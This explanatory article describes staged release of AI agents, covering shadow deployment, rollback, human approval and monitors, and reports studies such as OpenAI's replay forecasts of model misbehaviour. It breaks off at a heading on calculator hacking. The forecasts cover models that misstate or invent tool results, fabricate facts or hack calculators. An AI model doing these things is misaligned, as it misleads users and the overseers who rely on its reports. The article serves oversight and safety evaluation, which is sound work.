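# Shadow deployment, rollback and human override as safeguards for autonomous AI agents

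## Three safeguards and the stages of a release

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, with limited human direction. There is no consensus definition, so the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features such as some independent planning and action. Companies now give agents work that moves money and changes records. Before an agent does that work alone, its operators can use three safeguards. In a shadow deployment, the agent runs on live inputs while the operators record its proposed actions without carrying them out. A rollback returns the agent, or the things it has changed, to an earlier state. Human override is a person's decision to reject, replace, interrupt or reverse what the agent proposes or does.

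An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, pays a refund, updates the order record and emails the customer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent because it involves exceptions and judgement calls that fixed rules handle badly.

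The model at the centre of this agent only produces text. To pay for the kettle, it produces a tool call, a structured request to read or change something outside the model. This one names the payment tool, the order number and the amount. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to the tools; management of the context, meaning the text the model works from; and controls such as limits and checks. Permissions belong to the controls, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) sorts actions into those the harness allows automatically, those that need approval and those it prohibits. A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's context. Reading the complaint and looking up the order have no side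 effects, whereas making the payment, altering the record and sending the email do.

The safeguards depend largely on the harness. The same model with the same instructions is a shadow agent if the harness only logs its payment request, a supervised agent if the harness holds the request until a person approves it, and an autonomous agent if the harness sends the request straight to the payment system. Telling the model in the prompt not to pay anything yet is a weak substitute, because the model may misinterpret the instruction. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, based on their experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. They deliberately left the approval step out of one of their tool servers because they want approval to happen in the harness, where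 the operator can see it. If someone connects that server to a harness without an approval step, the agent can move instruments without human review.

All three safeguards are older than language models. Software engineers learned to release a new version to a small share of traffic first (a canary release) and to restore the old version if the measurements got worse. The idea of undoing actions comes from databases. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces its account of reversible actions to the "sagas" of Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who in 1987 split long transactions into short steps and gave each one a compensating step to run if a later step failed. Research on human override comes from the study of people who supervise automated machinery. Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that automation leaves the operator with the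 hardest interventions and takes away the daily practice needed to make them.

### The usual order of release

Operators combine the safeguards by giving an agent authority in stages.

| Stage | What the refund agent does | What the operators learn | Who can pay a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Handles prepared complaints, including known traps | Accuracy compared with other versions, on cases somebody thought of | Nobody: the tools are copies |
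| Replay | Works through last month's complaints | Performance on a realistic mix of cases, judged in hindsight | Nobody: staff closed these cases long ago |
| Shadow deployment | Proposes a refund for each live complaint | How its proposals compare with staff decisions on current work | Staff |
| Action with approval | Prepares each payment and waits | Which payments staff accept, and whether the tools work for real | The agent, once a person agrees |
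| Canary release | Pays alone on a small share of complaints | Outcomes compared with the old process | The agent, within limits, while a named person can stop it |
| Wider autonomy | Pays alone within fixed limits | Long-run outcomes and rare cases | The agent, with staff on the exceptions |

Sources differ somewhat on the list of stages. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds a stage before shadow mode in which testers deliberately attack the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, allows full deployment only after the operators have tested rollback and monitoring. Neither sequence has a separate stage for action with approval. How much that matters depends on the agent. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a canary may be enough for an agent that only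 reads and summarises, while an agent that modifies records may be better suited to shadow mode or approval than to live execution. The refund agent modifies records.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to act. Both change from stage to stage, but not necessarily together. A shadow agent can have plenty of autonomy and almost no action-space if it plans a whole refund by itself but cannot execute any of it. At the approval stage, its action-space grows to include payments, but a person must approve the plan before any money is paid.

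In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that keep online services running, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence each stage provides, from E0 for a mere proposal to E4. Offline benchmarks provide E1 evidence, which supports comparisons of accuracy but doesn't show how a system behaves when failures arise on their own. Accuracy scores can also overstate how well a system diagnoses failures. In one benchmark they cite, agents named the right faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but the figure fell to 61.5% when the causal path also had to be correct and to 20.7% for the complete set of root causes. Similarly, a refund agent could pay the right amount for a reason that would be wrong on the next order.

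Replay of past production cases earns E2 because the mix of cases is realistic but whoever scores them already knows how they ended. Shadow workflows share grade E3 with user studies and with components that run in production without a controlled comparison. This grade shows that people use the system, but not whether it improved anything. Nobody pays the refunds that a shadow agent proposes, so nobody can find out whether those customers would have come back satisfied or with a second false claim. Only a canary or another forward-looking comparison that measures both recovery and harm reaches E4. Zhao and colleagues add that a claim may never go beyond the highest stage its makers tested, and that the grade applies to the component they tested, so a year of faultless order lookups in production is not evidence about payment decisions.

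Their recommended path for adoption follows the same order. The first action to automate should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. (A refund payment is hard to reverse, so the shop might start with the order record.) The operators then replay past incidents, compare the agent with simple rules and with what people did at the time, and score it on correctness, cost, speed and readiness to abstain. Next, the agent runs in read-only shadow mode on live incidents, and only humans may change anything. Supervised actions follow, each with stated preconditions, a preview, an approval, a check afterwards and a way to undo it. The agent should act alone only after repeated evidence from shadow and canary runs, and then only within a fixed set of actions.

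The staged path is so far mostly advice, with little record of anyone completing it. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated on their own but had read-only access, and two could change the service they looked after. None worked at the middle level, where an agent carries out actions that a person has approved one by one. Of the two that could make changes, one was tested in a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and the other on interactive benchmarks. Neither has E4 evidence. The only E4 result in the wider literature they reviewed is for Narya, an older system that moved virtual machines away from failing hardware and chose from a narrow set of actions. The audit covers a sample of research papers from one field, and companies may well run agents with more authority without publishing anything about them.

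Zhao and colleagues treat promotion as a decision that operators can reverse. They ask operators to monitor how often the agent abstains, how often people override it, how often its changes need rolling back and how many cases fall outside the approved envelope. A rise in actions that the evidence does not support, or a change in what the monitoring covers, should send the agent back to shadow mode until replay and canary runs justify promoting it again. For example, if the shop's payment provider redesigns its interface, the evidence for trusting the refund agent comes from the old interface, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues don't specify how large the rise must be, so the shop has to set its own threshold, preferably before a dispute arises.

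### Restoring the agent and undoing its work

Returning an agent to shadow mode removes its ability to act without changing its version. A version rollback restores the earlier model, prompt, tools and settings. Undo reverses changes the agent has already made to files, data or other systems. Engineers use "rollback" for both of the last two, and confusing them can lead to serious mistakes.

Say the shop installs a new prompt on Monday, and under it the agent misreads the returns policy and refunds orders long past the deadline. On Thursday a manager notices and restores last week's agent, which handles new complaints correctly. But customers still have the money and the emails sent since Monday, and the order records still show those refunds as valid. The restored agent will read those records the next time one of these customers writes. Version rollback stops the loss from growing, but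 the shop has to recover the money separately and may not succeed.

The same holds for ordinary software. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a faulty release makes a payment service fill up its memory, slow down and set off a flood of retries from the checkout. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but they count the service as recovered only when its performance and the queues behind it are acceptable again.

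Zhai and colleagues make a similar distinction within a single task. An agent's context and accumulated information are data, and the operator can always cut them back to an earlier point. How much of the outside world's state anyone can restore depends on what the agent did there. The agent's version, like its context, is easy to restore, because a shop that has kept a copy of last week's prompt and settings (and can still get the same model) only has to load it.

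### Four classes of action

For the hard side, Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it would take to reverse them:

- No change: the action leaves the world as it was, as when an agent reads a file or queries a database. They label this class "idempotent", a word that usually covers any action whose repetition adds nothing, so their use is narrower than the common one.
- Exactly undoable: for the action $a$ there is an inverse $a^{-1}$, and doing one after the other leaves everything as it was. Creating a file and then deleting it is their example.
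- Compensable: no exact inverse exists, but a further action brings the world to an acceptable state. An agent can follow a wrong email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible: no compensation exists, or it costs too much. They list settled financial transactions, and the deletion of unique data with no backup.

The refund agent's first two steps, reading the complaint and looking up the order, change nothing. Updating the order record is exactly undoable as long as the harness saved the old entry and nobody has acted on the new one. The email is compensable because the shop can send a correction, though the customer will already have read the first message. The payment is irreversible once it settles. If the customer agrees to return the money, the payment is in effect compensable, but the shop can't control whether that happens, so it is safer to plan for the payment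 as irreversible.

An action's class depends on its surroundings as well as on the action itself. An update to the order record, for example, is easy to undo if a copy was saved, but otherwise the old entry may be lost permanently. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model cannot make an action already taken easier to reverse. Better tools can, and so can a workflow that delays the irreversible step. For the refund agent, this means finishing every check that might reveal a mistake before sending the payment.

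They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that fall in the first two classes. If the refund agent has one tool per step, three of its five tools qualify and the ratio is 0.6. This measure is crude, because adding two more lookup tools would raise it to 5/7, about 0.71, without making the payments any easier to recover.

Their experiments support the narrower claim that an agent changing course should reverse as little as possible. In 1,008 runs on simulated office tasks, the user's instructions changed partway through. One method went back only to the first action that conflicted with the new instructions, while another reversed what it could and started again. A separate model scored the quality of the first method's results at 3.07 out of 5 and the second's at 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. The first method discarded 0.78 completed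 steps per run and the second 11.41. All the tools were simulated, so no payments settled, and the runs tested a user's change of mind rather than an agent's error.

IMDA recommends requiring a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Reversibility is a reasonable first guide to which actions need approval, but it is not enough on its own. A $5 refund is irreversible but hardly matters, while a change to the price list can be undone but could cost the shop thousands before anyone does so. OpenAI advises rating each tool as low, medium or high risk on several grounds, including whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake. The shop could then let small refunds through and hold large ones for staff approval.

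## Running an agent in shadow on live work

To run the refund agent in shadow, the shop gives it a copy of every new complaint while a member of staff settles the original as before. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, call this "the most important discipline" in their 90-day plan for introducing a first agent at a small company. They expect it to expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and uncounted correction work by employees. Their position paper is not based on a trial, but the expectation is reasonable because all of these problems depend on the company's real systems and staff.

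### From the complaint to a stored proposal

The agent should receive the complaint as it arrived, at about the time staff receive it. Staff change the records that the agent reads, so if the agent starts an hour late, someone may already have marked the kettle as refunded. The agent will then find the refund and propose nothing, and the shop won't learn how the agent would have judged the complaint. A shop that can't run the agent straight away can save a copy of the order record when the complaint comes in and let the agent read that.

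The lookup tools read live data during a shadow run. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to keep credentials and general-purpose command lines out of the model's context, so that the platform enforces the limits. The shop's simplest protection is to give the shadow harness read-only credentials. If a bug in the code that intercepts payments lets a request through, the payment system will still reject it. Some reads need care too, because opening a message in a shared inbox can mark it as read, and staff may then skip it.

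When the agent makes a tool call that would change something, the harness stores the call instead of forwarding it. The agent still needs a reply before it can continue. The harness could end the run at the payment, but then the shop would never see the email the agent would have written. It could instead return a made-up "payment accepted" so that the agent carries on, but everything after that point would depend on the made-up reply. This does little harm with the refund agent, which makes its changes at the end of the job. An agent that reads the results of its own changes needs better stand-ins for its tools, as it does in a replay of past work.

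Interception also leaves the payment connection untested. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy in steps, has separate modes for the two problems. Its "staged" mode, which most other sources call shadow mode, previews proposed changes without making them. Its "shadow evaluation" makes the changes for real, on a target outside production. GitHub recommends the preview when the main worry is the quality of decisions, and the separate target when operators need to check permissions, or whether simultaneous runs collide or repeat each other's work. The shop could use a test account at its payment provider as the target. GitHub advises keeping such a target thin and disposable, so that nobody starts to treat it as the true record.

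The harness must save each proposal when the agent makes it. GitHub warns against reconstructing predictions from logs afterwards. By then the order record has changed, and whoever reconstructs the proposal knows how the complaint ended. A useful entry includes the tool calls with their arguments, the text and records the agent read, the time, and the exact versions of the model, prompt, tools and settings.

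### Comparing proposals with staff decisions

Staff should decide without seeing the agent's answer, so that their decisions are an independent check on it. If the screen already shows "refund $40", some people will accept it without checking the order, and the agreement rate will rise even though the agent's judgement is no better. People who distrust the agent may look for reasons to disagree with it.

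Hospitals have used this arrangement for predictive models and call it a "silent trial". These models call no tools, so they are not agents, but the problem of comparison is the same. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model ran on new patients in real time while clinicians could not see its predictions. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The investigators traced the fall to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial data. A shop's agent could easily face a similar change in format if customers start to send videos of broken kettles instead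 of photographs.

A hospital can sometimes check a model's predictions against what later happened. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent deployment covering 1,052 admissions, in which a model predicted each child's length of stay on arrival. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians and later compared them with the actual stays. The shop can only compare a proposed refund with a person's decision about the same complaint, and that decision may be wrong. Even hospitals have no settled method for silent trials. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 survey of such trials, which found that terms and reporting varied widely and that no formal guidance existed.

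Some entries in the shop's records aren't human decisions. A script may close every complaint that has gone unanswered for two weeks, and the shop should leave those closures out of the comparison. GitHub therefore asks operators to record where each later correction came from, including whether a person or a program made it and whether the source is trustworthy.

Someone then has to grade the cases where the agent and the staff member disagree. Either one may have misread the returns policy. Both answers may be acceptable, as when the policy allows either a refund or a replacement. Or the staff member may have learned something in a phone call that was never recorded, in which case the fix is to improve the data rather than the prompt. The grader should see the two answers without knowing whose they are. A random sample of the agreements is also worth grading, because staff and agent can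 make the same mistake, and the agent can reach the right answer for a bad reason.

The shop uses the grades to decide what to fix, and each fix creates a new version of the agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* has operators freeze a candidate before they test it, so it's clear which version the results describe. If the shop rewrites the prompt after 1,500 complaints and then counts the next 500 towards a target of 2,000, three quarters of its evidence comes from an agent it no longer plans to use. A material change that would send a promoted agent back to shadow should also restart a count still in progress. The shop should decide beforehand which changes are material. A new model, prompt, tool or returns policy surely qualifies, but a correction to the wording of a log message doesn't.

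### What to measure

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents, recommends several kinds of evidence for deciding whether to promote an agent. These include agreement with human decisions, abstentions, incidents, policy violations, speed, cost, and whether performance is stable across shifts, teams and data conditions. It sets no thresholds, on the grounds that these depend on the field.

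Suppose $N$ complaints arrive, the agent abstains on $A$ of them, and it differs from staff on $D$ of the rest. The abstention rate is $A/N$ and the disagreement rate is $D/(N-A)$. The shop needs to track both rates, because an agent can lower its disagreement rate by abstaining on everything difficult. Some abstention is still useful. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system in which a separate trained critic can abstain and pass a case to an operator when confidence is low or the case looks unfamiliar.

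A low disagreement rate can mean very little if most cases have the same answer. If staff pay 90% of refund claims in full, an agent that pays every claim in full without reading it will disagree with them on only 10%. It is therefore useful to compare the agent with the simplest workable rule. In this example, an agent with 9% disagreement is barely better than a rule of paying every claim.

Some disagreements also cost more than others. Twenty proposals that are each $2 too generous would cost the shop $40, while one proposal to refund a $900 coffee machine twice would cost $900. The sample code for shadow validation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a safety model alongside the new and production controllers, so the comparison can cover whether actions are dangerous as well as whether they differ. For the refund agent, a fixed list of unsafe proposals would be enough: paying the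 wrong person, paying more than the purchase price, or paying twice. The harness can check every proposal against this list, including those where staff made the same mistake.

Averages can hide a group of cases that the agent handles badly. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which evaluates policies for routing tasks among agents, warns that a policy can help with research tasks and harm document workflows while its overall figure looks good. In the shop, 1,000 decided complaints might include 950 from domestic customers, with 19 disagreements, and 50 from overseas customers, with 20. The overall disagreement rate would be 3.9%, but it would be 2% for domestic customers and 40% for overseas ones, perhaps because the agent ignores import duty.

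### The AI Autonomy Coefficient

*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) proposes α, the share of decisions the AI makes alone, as a single measure of readiness. The measure is meant to expose products that companies sell as AI although people do most of the work, and the paper argues that a system with α below 0.5 should not pass for an AI product.

Their release algorithm has an offline phase and a shadow phase, each with the same target, for example 0.8. Offline, α is the share of test decisions on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. If it falls short, the developers go back to training. In the shadow phase, the algorithm collects the AI's decision on each task and the decision of a person who hasn't seen it. If the two differ, it labels the task "Human-Required". With $T$ tasks, of which $H$ carry that label,

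$$\alpha_{\text{shadow}} = \frac{T-H}{T}.$$

A result below the target again sends the developers back to training. Otherwise the system goes live, and the operators keep monitoring α.

The design has real merits, since the person decides without seeing the agent's answer and the target is set before the run. But it treats every disagreement as proof that the task needed a human. When the agent applies the policy correctly and a tired employee doesn't, the algorithm counts the case against the agent. It also treats every agreement as proof that the agent could have worked alone. An agent that paid every claim without reading it would score 0.9 in a shop where staff pay 90% of claims, and would pass. The formula ignores severity, so a rounding difference weighs as much as a double payment.

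The symbol's meaning also changes, from confidence offline to agreement in shadow to decisions made without intervention in production. A shadow score of 0.85 therefore does not predict that the system will handle 85% of its work unaided.

Mairittha and colleagues tested the gate on one product. The product's predecessor had an α of 0.38. The new system first scored 0.45, then reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering, above the target of 0.8. They don't report the number of tasks or break down the disagreements. They attribute the final score to A/B testing, and their algorithm treats "shadow/A/B" as one environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the two because in an A/B test the new system acts on part of the traffic. The 0.85 may therefore come from a system that was already making decisions.

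### Fixing the criteria in advance

The people who decide whether an agent is ready often built it. If they choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that the agent meets. *MetaRoute-Bench* recommends that operators set acceptance criteria before testing, a practice scientists call pre-registration. It suggests a minimum success rate, a maximum response time for the slowest 5% of cases, a maximum cost per success and a maximum rate of tool failures that the system does not recover from.

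*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) reports a deployment that followed such rules. Wu ran a monitor for an agent system's output in shadow, not an agent that acts. The monitor looks for reports in which the system has turned an internal error into fluent, believable text, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" built from captured error pages. Five fixed rules scan each text. If one fires, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word. In shadow mode, the verdicts appear in a labelled section of a daily report. In enforcing mode, they also lower the system's quality scores and can alert a person.

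Before deployment, the fixed rules caught all 6 faulty texts taken from known incidents and raised no alarm on 4 sound ones. They caught none of the 4 faulty texts of kinds for which nobody had written a rule. The monitor also reads only user-facing text, and 16 of the 24 past incidents that Wu labelled had left none.

In the first shadow run in production, a rule against repeated filler text raised a false alarm on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately share. In enforcing mode, this would have happened every day. Wu corrected the rule the same day and reran the offline tests. The registered shadow window opened after that, on 30 June 2026, so all 26 days of it cover the corrected version. No verdicts were issued during the window.

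Wu had registered three conditions for promotion before reading the shadow data:

- no false-alarm pattern remained unfixed;
- the monitor had made at least one confirmed detection, or the window was clean;
- a quiet day cost almost nothing.

The monitor met all three conditions, the second through its clean window. The second condition is weak because a monitor that cannot fire would also meet it. Wu argues that a silent detector adds no noise and can be put back in shadow by changing one setting. That is reasonable for a monitor that only scores and alerts, but the condition would be a poor rule for the refund agent, because an agent that abstained on every complaint would also meet it.

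Enforcing mode was to run for 14 days. Wu excluded one day under the rules and lost another because the computer was off, which left 12 observed days. The monitor issued no verdicts in them. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{true alarms}+\text{false alarms}},$$

and with no alarms it is 0/0, which is undefined. Wu's rules forbade reporting this as 100%. A later count, up to 5 October, found 56 more entries in enforcing mode and still no verdict. Perhaps there was nothing to catch, or perhaps the monitor could not catch what was there. The live data can't separate these, and the 0 of 4 on new patterns is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

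According to Wu's abstract, Wu fixed the pre-registered rules for analysing the enforcing period before that period began. The detailed account dates them to 31 July, five days after the first day in enforcing mode but before Wu read the data. The delay is very unlikely to have changed the result, because there were no verdicts to classify.

Wu's most useful findings for other operators are three faults in how the system's parts were connected, none of which caused an error message. While preparing the promotion, Wu found that the mode setting never reached the monitor, because the launcher didn't load the file that contained it. Switching the monitor "on" would have left it in shadow indefinitely. Wu also found during the preparation that automated tests had been writing invented failures into the production history, about three times a day for some two months. On the first day in enforcing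 mode, an audit found that the program was adding the monitor's verdicts only after it had composed the prompt for the quality scores. The scores were therefore exactly what they would have been in shadow, although the reports were labelled as if the verdicts had affected them.

All of this comes from one system. Wu designed it, runs it and judged the monitor's performance, with an AI model as engineering partner. The case is good evidence that checking the switch before using it finds faults, but it provides little evidence about how well shadow results predict an agent's performance once it acts. A refund agent makes a proposal on nearly every complaint, so a month in shadow would give the shop many comparisons to grade, whereas Wu had only a column of zeros.

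### What shadow runs add to sandbox tests

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried to measure how many faults shadow runs find that tests in an isolated sandbox miss. Their embodied agent controls a robot body through separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. They ask when a new version of a module may replace the old one.

For each candidate version of a module, the system first checks whether the planner can still call it, whether existing safety policies cover what it does, whether its behaviour has shifted, and whether the robot can still recover if the module fails. The candidate then runs in a sandbox with artificial disturbances, and after that in shadow beside the active version. If it passes, it becomes active under monitoring, and the system can restore the old version.

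Qin and colleagues made 14 candidates for each of the three modules, 6 sound and 8 with planted faults. They repeated the experiments with different random seeds, the starting values that determine object positions, sensor noise and delays. The initial checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and none of the 18 sound ones. Over six rounds of upgrades and 15 seeds, they compared the staged process with keeping the old modules and with installing every candidate at once. The final round gave these results:

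| Measure | Old modules kept | Every candidate installed | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a policy | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The difference in completed tasks between the last two columns could be due to chance (p = 0.094), although Qin and colleagues think caution probably reduces performance somewhat. The evidence for a difference in unsafe behaviour is much stronger (p = 0.003).

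To isolate the value of shadow runs, Qin and colleagues counted detections over five seeds. Per seed, the sandbox revealed 24 cases of policy drift (behaviour that moves towards or beyond the limits of the safety policies), 18 stalls and 6 cases of weakened recovery. It revealed no retry instability, where a module repeats failed attempts too often. Shadow runs revealed 8 cases of retry instability and 17 further cases of policy drift. Those 25 cases are 34% of these 73 detections. Qin and colleagues put the shadow share at 40%, and the difference is presumably stalls that only shadow runs exposed. They attribute the retry cases to the more realistic delays that candidates faced in shadow than in the sandbox.

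Without the shadow stage, unsafe activations would have risen from 0% to an estimated 6.2%, while task success would have barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.2%. An operator who watched only task success would have concluded that the shadow stage was useless. These figures come mostly from recalculating recorded runs, so they are weaker evidence than a new experiment.

Qin and colleagues recorded no unsafe activations, but rollback failed in about one attempt in five. They introduced disturbances after activating new versions and counted how often returning to the old version restored safe operation. It did so in 78.3% of attempts with sensor noise, 80.0% with unfamiliar object distributions, 81.7% with delayed movement and 78.3% with all three together. The overall rate was 79.6% over 48 attempts per seed (their abstract gives 79.8%). These tests ran in a simulator that can restore the robot's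 state instantly. A real arm holding an object would first have to get back to a safe position.

The shadow runs were simulated too. Two controllers can't operate one robot arm at once, so the candidate ran in a parallel simulator, and the "live" inputs came from the PyBullet physics simulator. The experimenters also planted the faults themselves. The results support running a second test under different timing and conditions, because it catches faults that the first one misses. The experiments did not measure how many more faults real traffic would reveal.

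### Promotion criteria for the refund agent

Before the shadow run begins, the shop could write down criteria like these for promoting the agent to the next stage, where it acts only with approval. The numbers are illustrative, and a shop should set its own based on how much damage mistakes would do.

| Criterion | Condition for promotion |
|---|---|
| Cases | The next 2,000 refund complaints about orders under $200, with none left out by hand |
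| Unsafe proposals | No payment to the wrong person, above the purchase price or for an item already refunded |
| Agent errors | At most 2% of the complaints the agent decides, after blind grading of all disagreements |
| Abstentions | At most 20% of complaints, and always when the customer threatens legal action |
| Subgroups | At most 4% agent errors for overseas orders, gifts and repeat claimants, each counted separately |
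| Agreements | The right order and the right policy rule in at least 95 of 100 agreements chosen at random |
| Records | A stored proposal or abstention for every complaint, and no change by the agent in production |
| Restart | A new count after any change to the model, prompt, tools, settings or returns policy |

Whether 2,000 complaints are enough depends on how rare the worst mistakes are, which is a separate calculation. The rule on legal threats follows Koch and Wellbrock's blueprint for an agent that answers customer requests, which requires escalation of such threats. The blueprint also requires escalation of all complaints, which would mean escalating every case the refund agent handles.

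Suppose the agent abstains on 300 of the 2,000 complaints and decides the other 1,700. It disagrees with staff on 136 of those, or 8%. The graders find both answers acceptable in 70 of the disagreements, the staff member wrong in 39 and the agent wrong in 27. The agent's error rate is 27/1,700, about 1.6%, which is within the limit. The sample of agreements and the records are also in order.

The autonomy coefficient, α, for the same run depends on whether abstentions count as "Human-Required", and the algorithm does not mention them. If only the 136 disagreements count, α is 1,864/2,000, or 0.93, and the agent meets the 0.8 target. If the 300 abstentions count too, α is 1,564/2,000, or 0.78, and the agent misses it.

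The agent fails the shop's own criteria for more specific reasons. Nine of its 27 errors were among the 110 gift complaints it decided, an error rate of about 8%. It also proposed a refund for a kettle that the shop had already refunded, because its lookup tool returned only the most recent entry in the order's history. The shop repairs the tool and tells the agent to abstain on gifts. The shop can try the new version on recorded complaints first, but the count towards promotion restarts at zero with the next live complaint. If the live run succeeds, the shop should put a test order through before relying on the new mode, to check that the payment request stops and waits for a person.

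## Replaying past work with simulated tools

A shadow run takes as long as the live work. If the shop receives 100 eligible complaints a day, its repaired refund agent needs 20 days to reach 2,000. A replay, which runs a new agent or model on recorded past inputs, can cover that many in an evening. The shop can also try three prompts on the same complaints, or run the agent ten times on one complaint to see whether its answer changes. The drawback is that the records the agent would have read have changed since the complaints came in.

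OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale as a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and calls the method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces it, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Most of the work concerns ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are easier to replay than agent runs.

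### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, starting with GPT-5.2's reply.
2. GPT-5.4 generates a new reply to the same message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
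4. For each behaviour on the list, a grader (another model with fixed instructions) marks the replies that show it. The share of marked replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write $X \to Y$ for a replay in which model $X$ answers conversations recorded with model $Y$. The rate of behaviour $c$ in that replay, $r_c(X \to Y)$, is the forecast of $r_c(X)$, the rate once people use $X$. The forecast here comes from $5.4 \to 5.2$.

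The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and about 200,000 are with each of three earlier models. OpenAI used only conversations whose users allow their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information first. It excluded some traffic, including Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to the rest.

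For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing tool results. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Because the final forecasts came after the release, Williams and colleagues call them only "outcome-blinded".

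### How close the forecasts came

The study measures error as a ratio. For a forecast rate $f$ and an actual rate $a$, the error factor is

$$\max\left(\frac{f}{a}, \frac{a}{f}\right),$$

so a forecast of double the true rate and a forecast of half of it both score 2. The median error factor was 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of 1.5 means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7. Someone who has only the forecast has to reason the other way. A forecast of 30 per 100,000 with an error of at most 1.5 puts the true rate somewhere between 20 and 45, and about half of the forecasts were at least that accurate. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

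Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the spread. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
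| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. False statements about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become much rarer, but they became more common.

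For a decision about release, it may be enough to know whether a behaviour will become more or less frequent. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the result was a tie, which counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the replay's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. But the ties also reveal a weakness of the older tests, because the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and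 GPT-5.1 while the test score stayed at zero.

The replay did not clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average on the preregistered score was no better (p = 0.66). The forecasts were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The result for larger changes is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change. A large predicted change could be real or an error in the replay, and OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make such a prediction hard to trust.

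### Calculator hacking and the source of the errors

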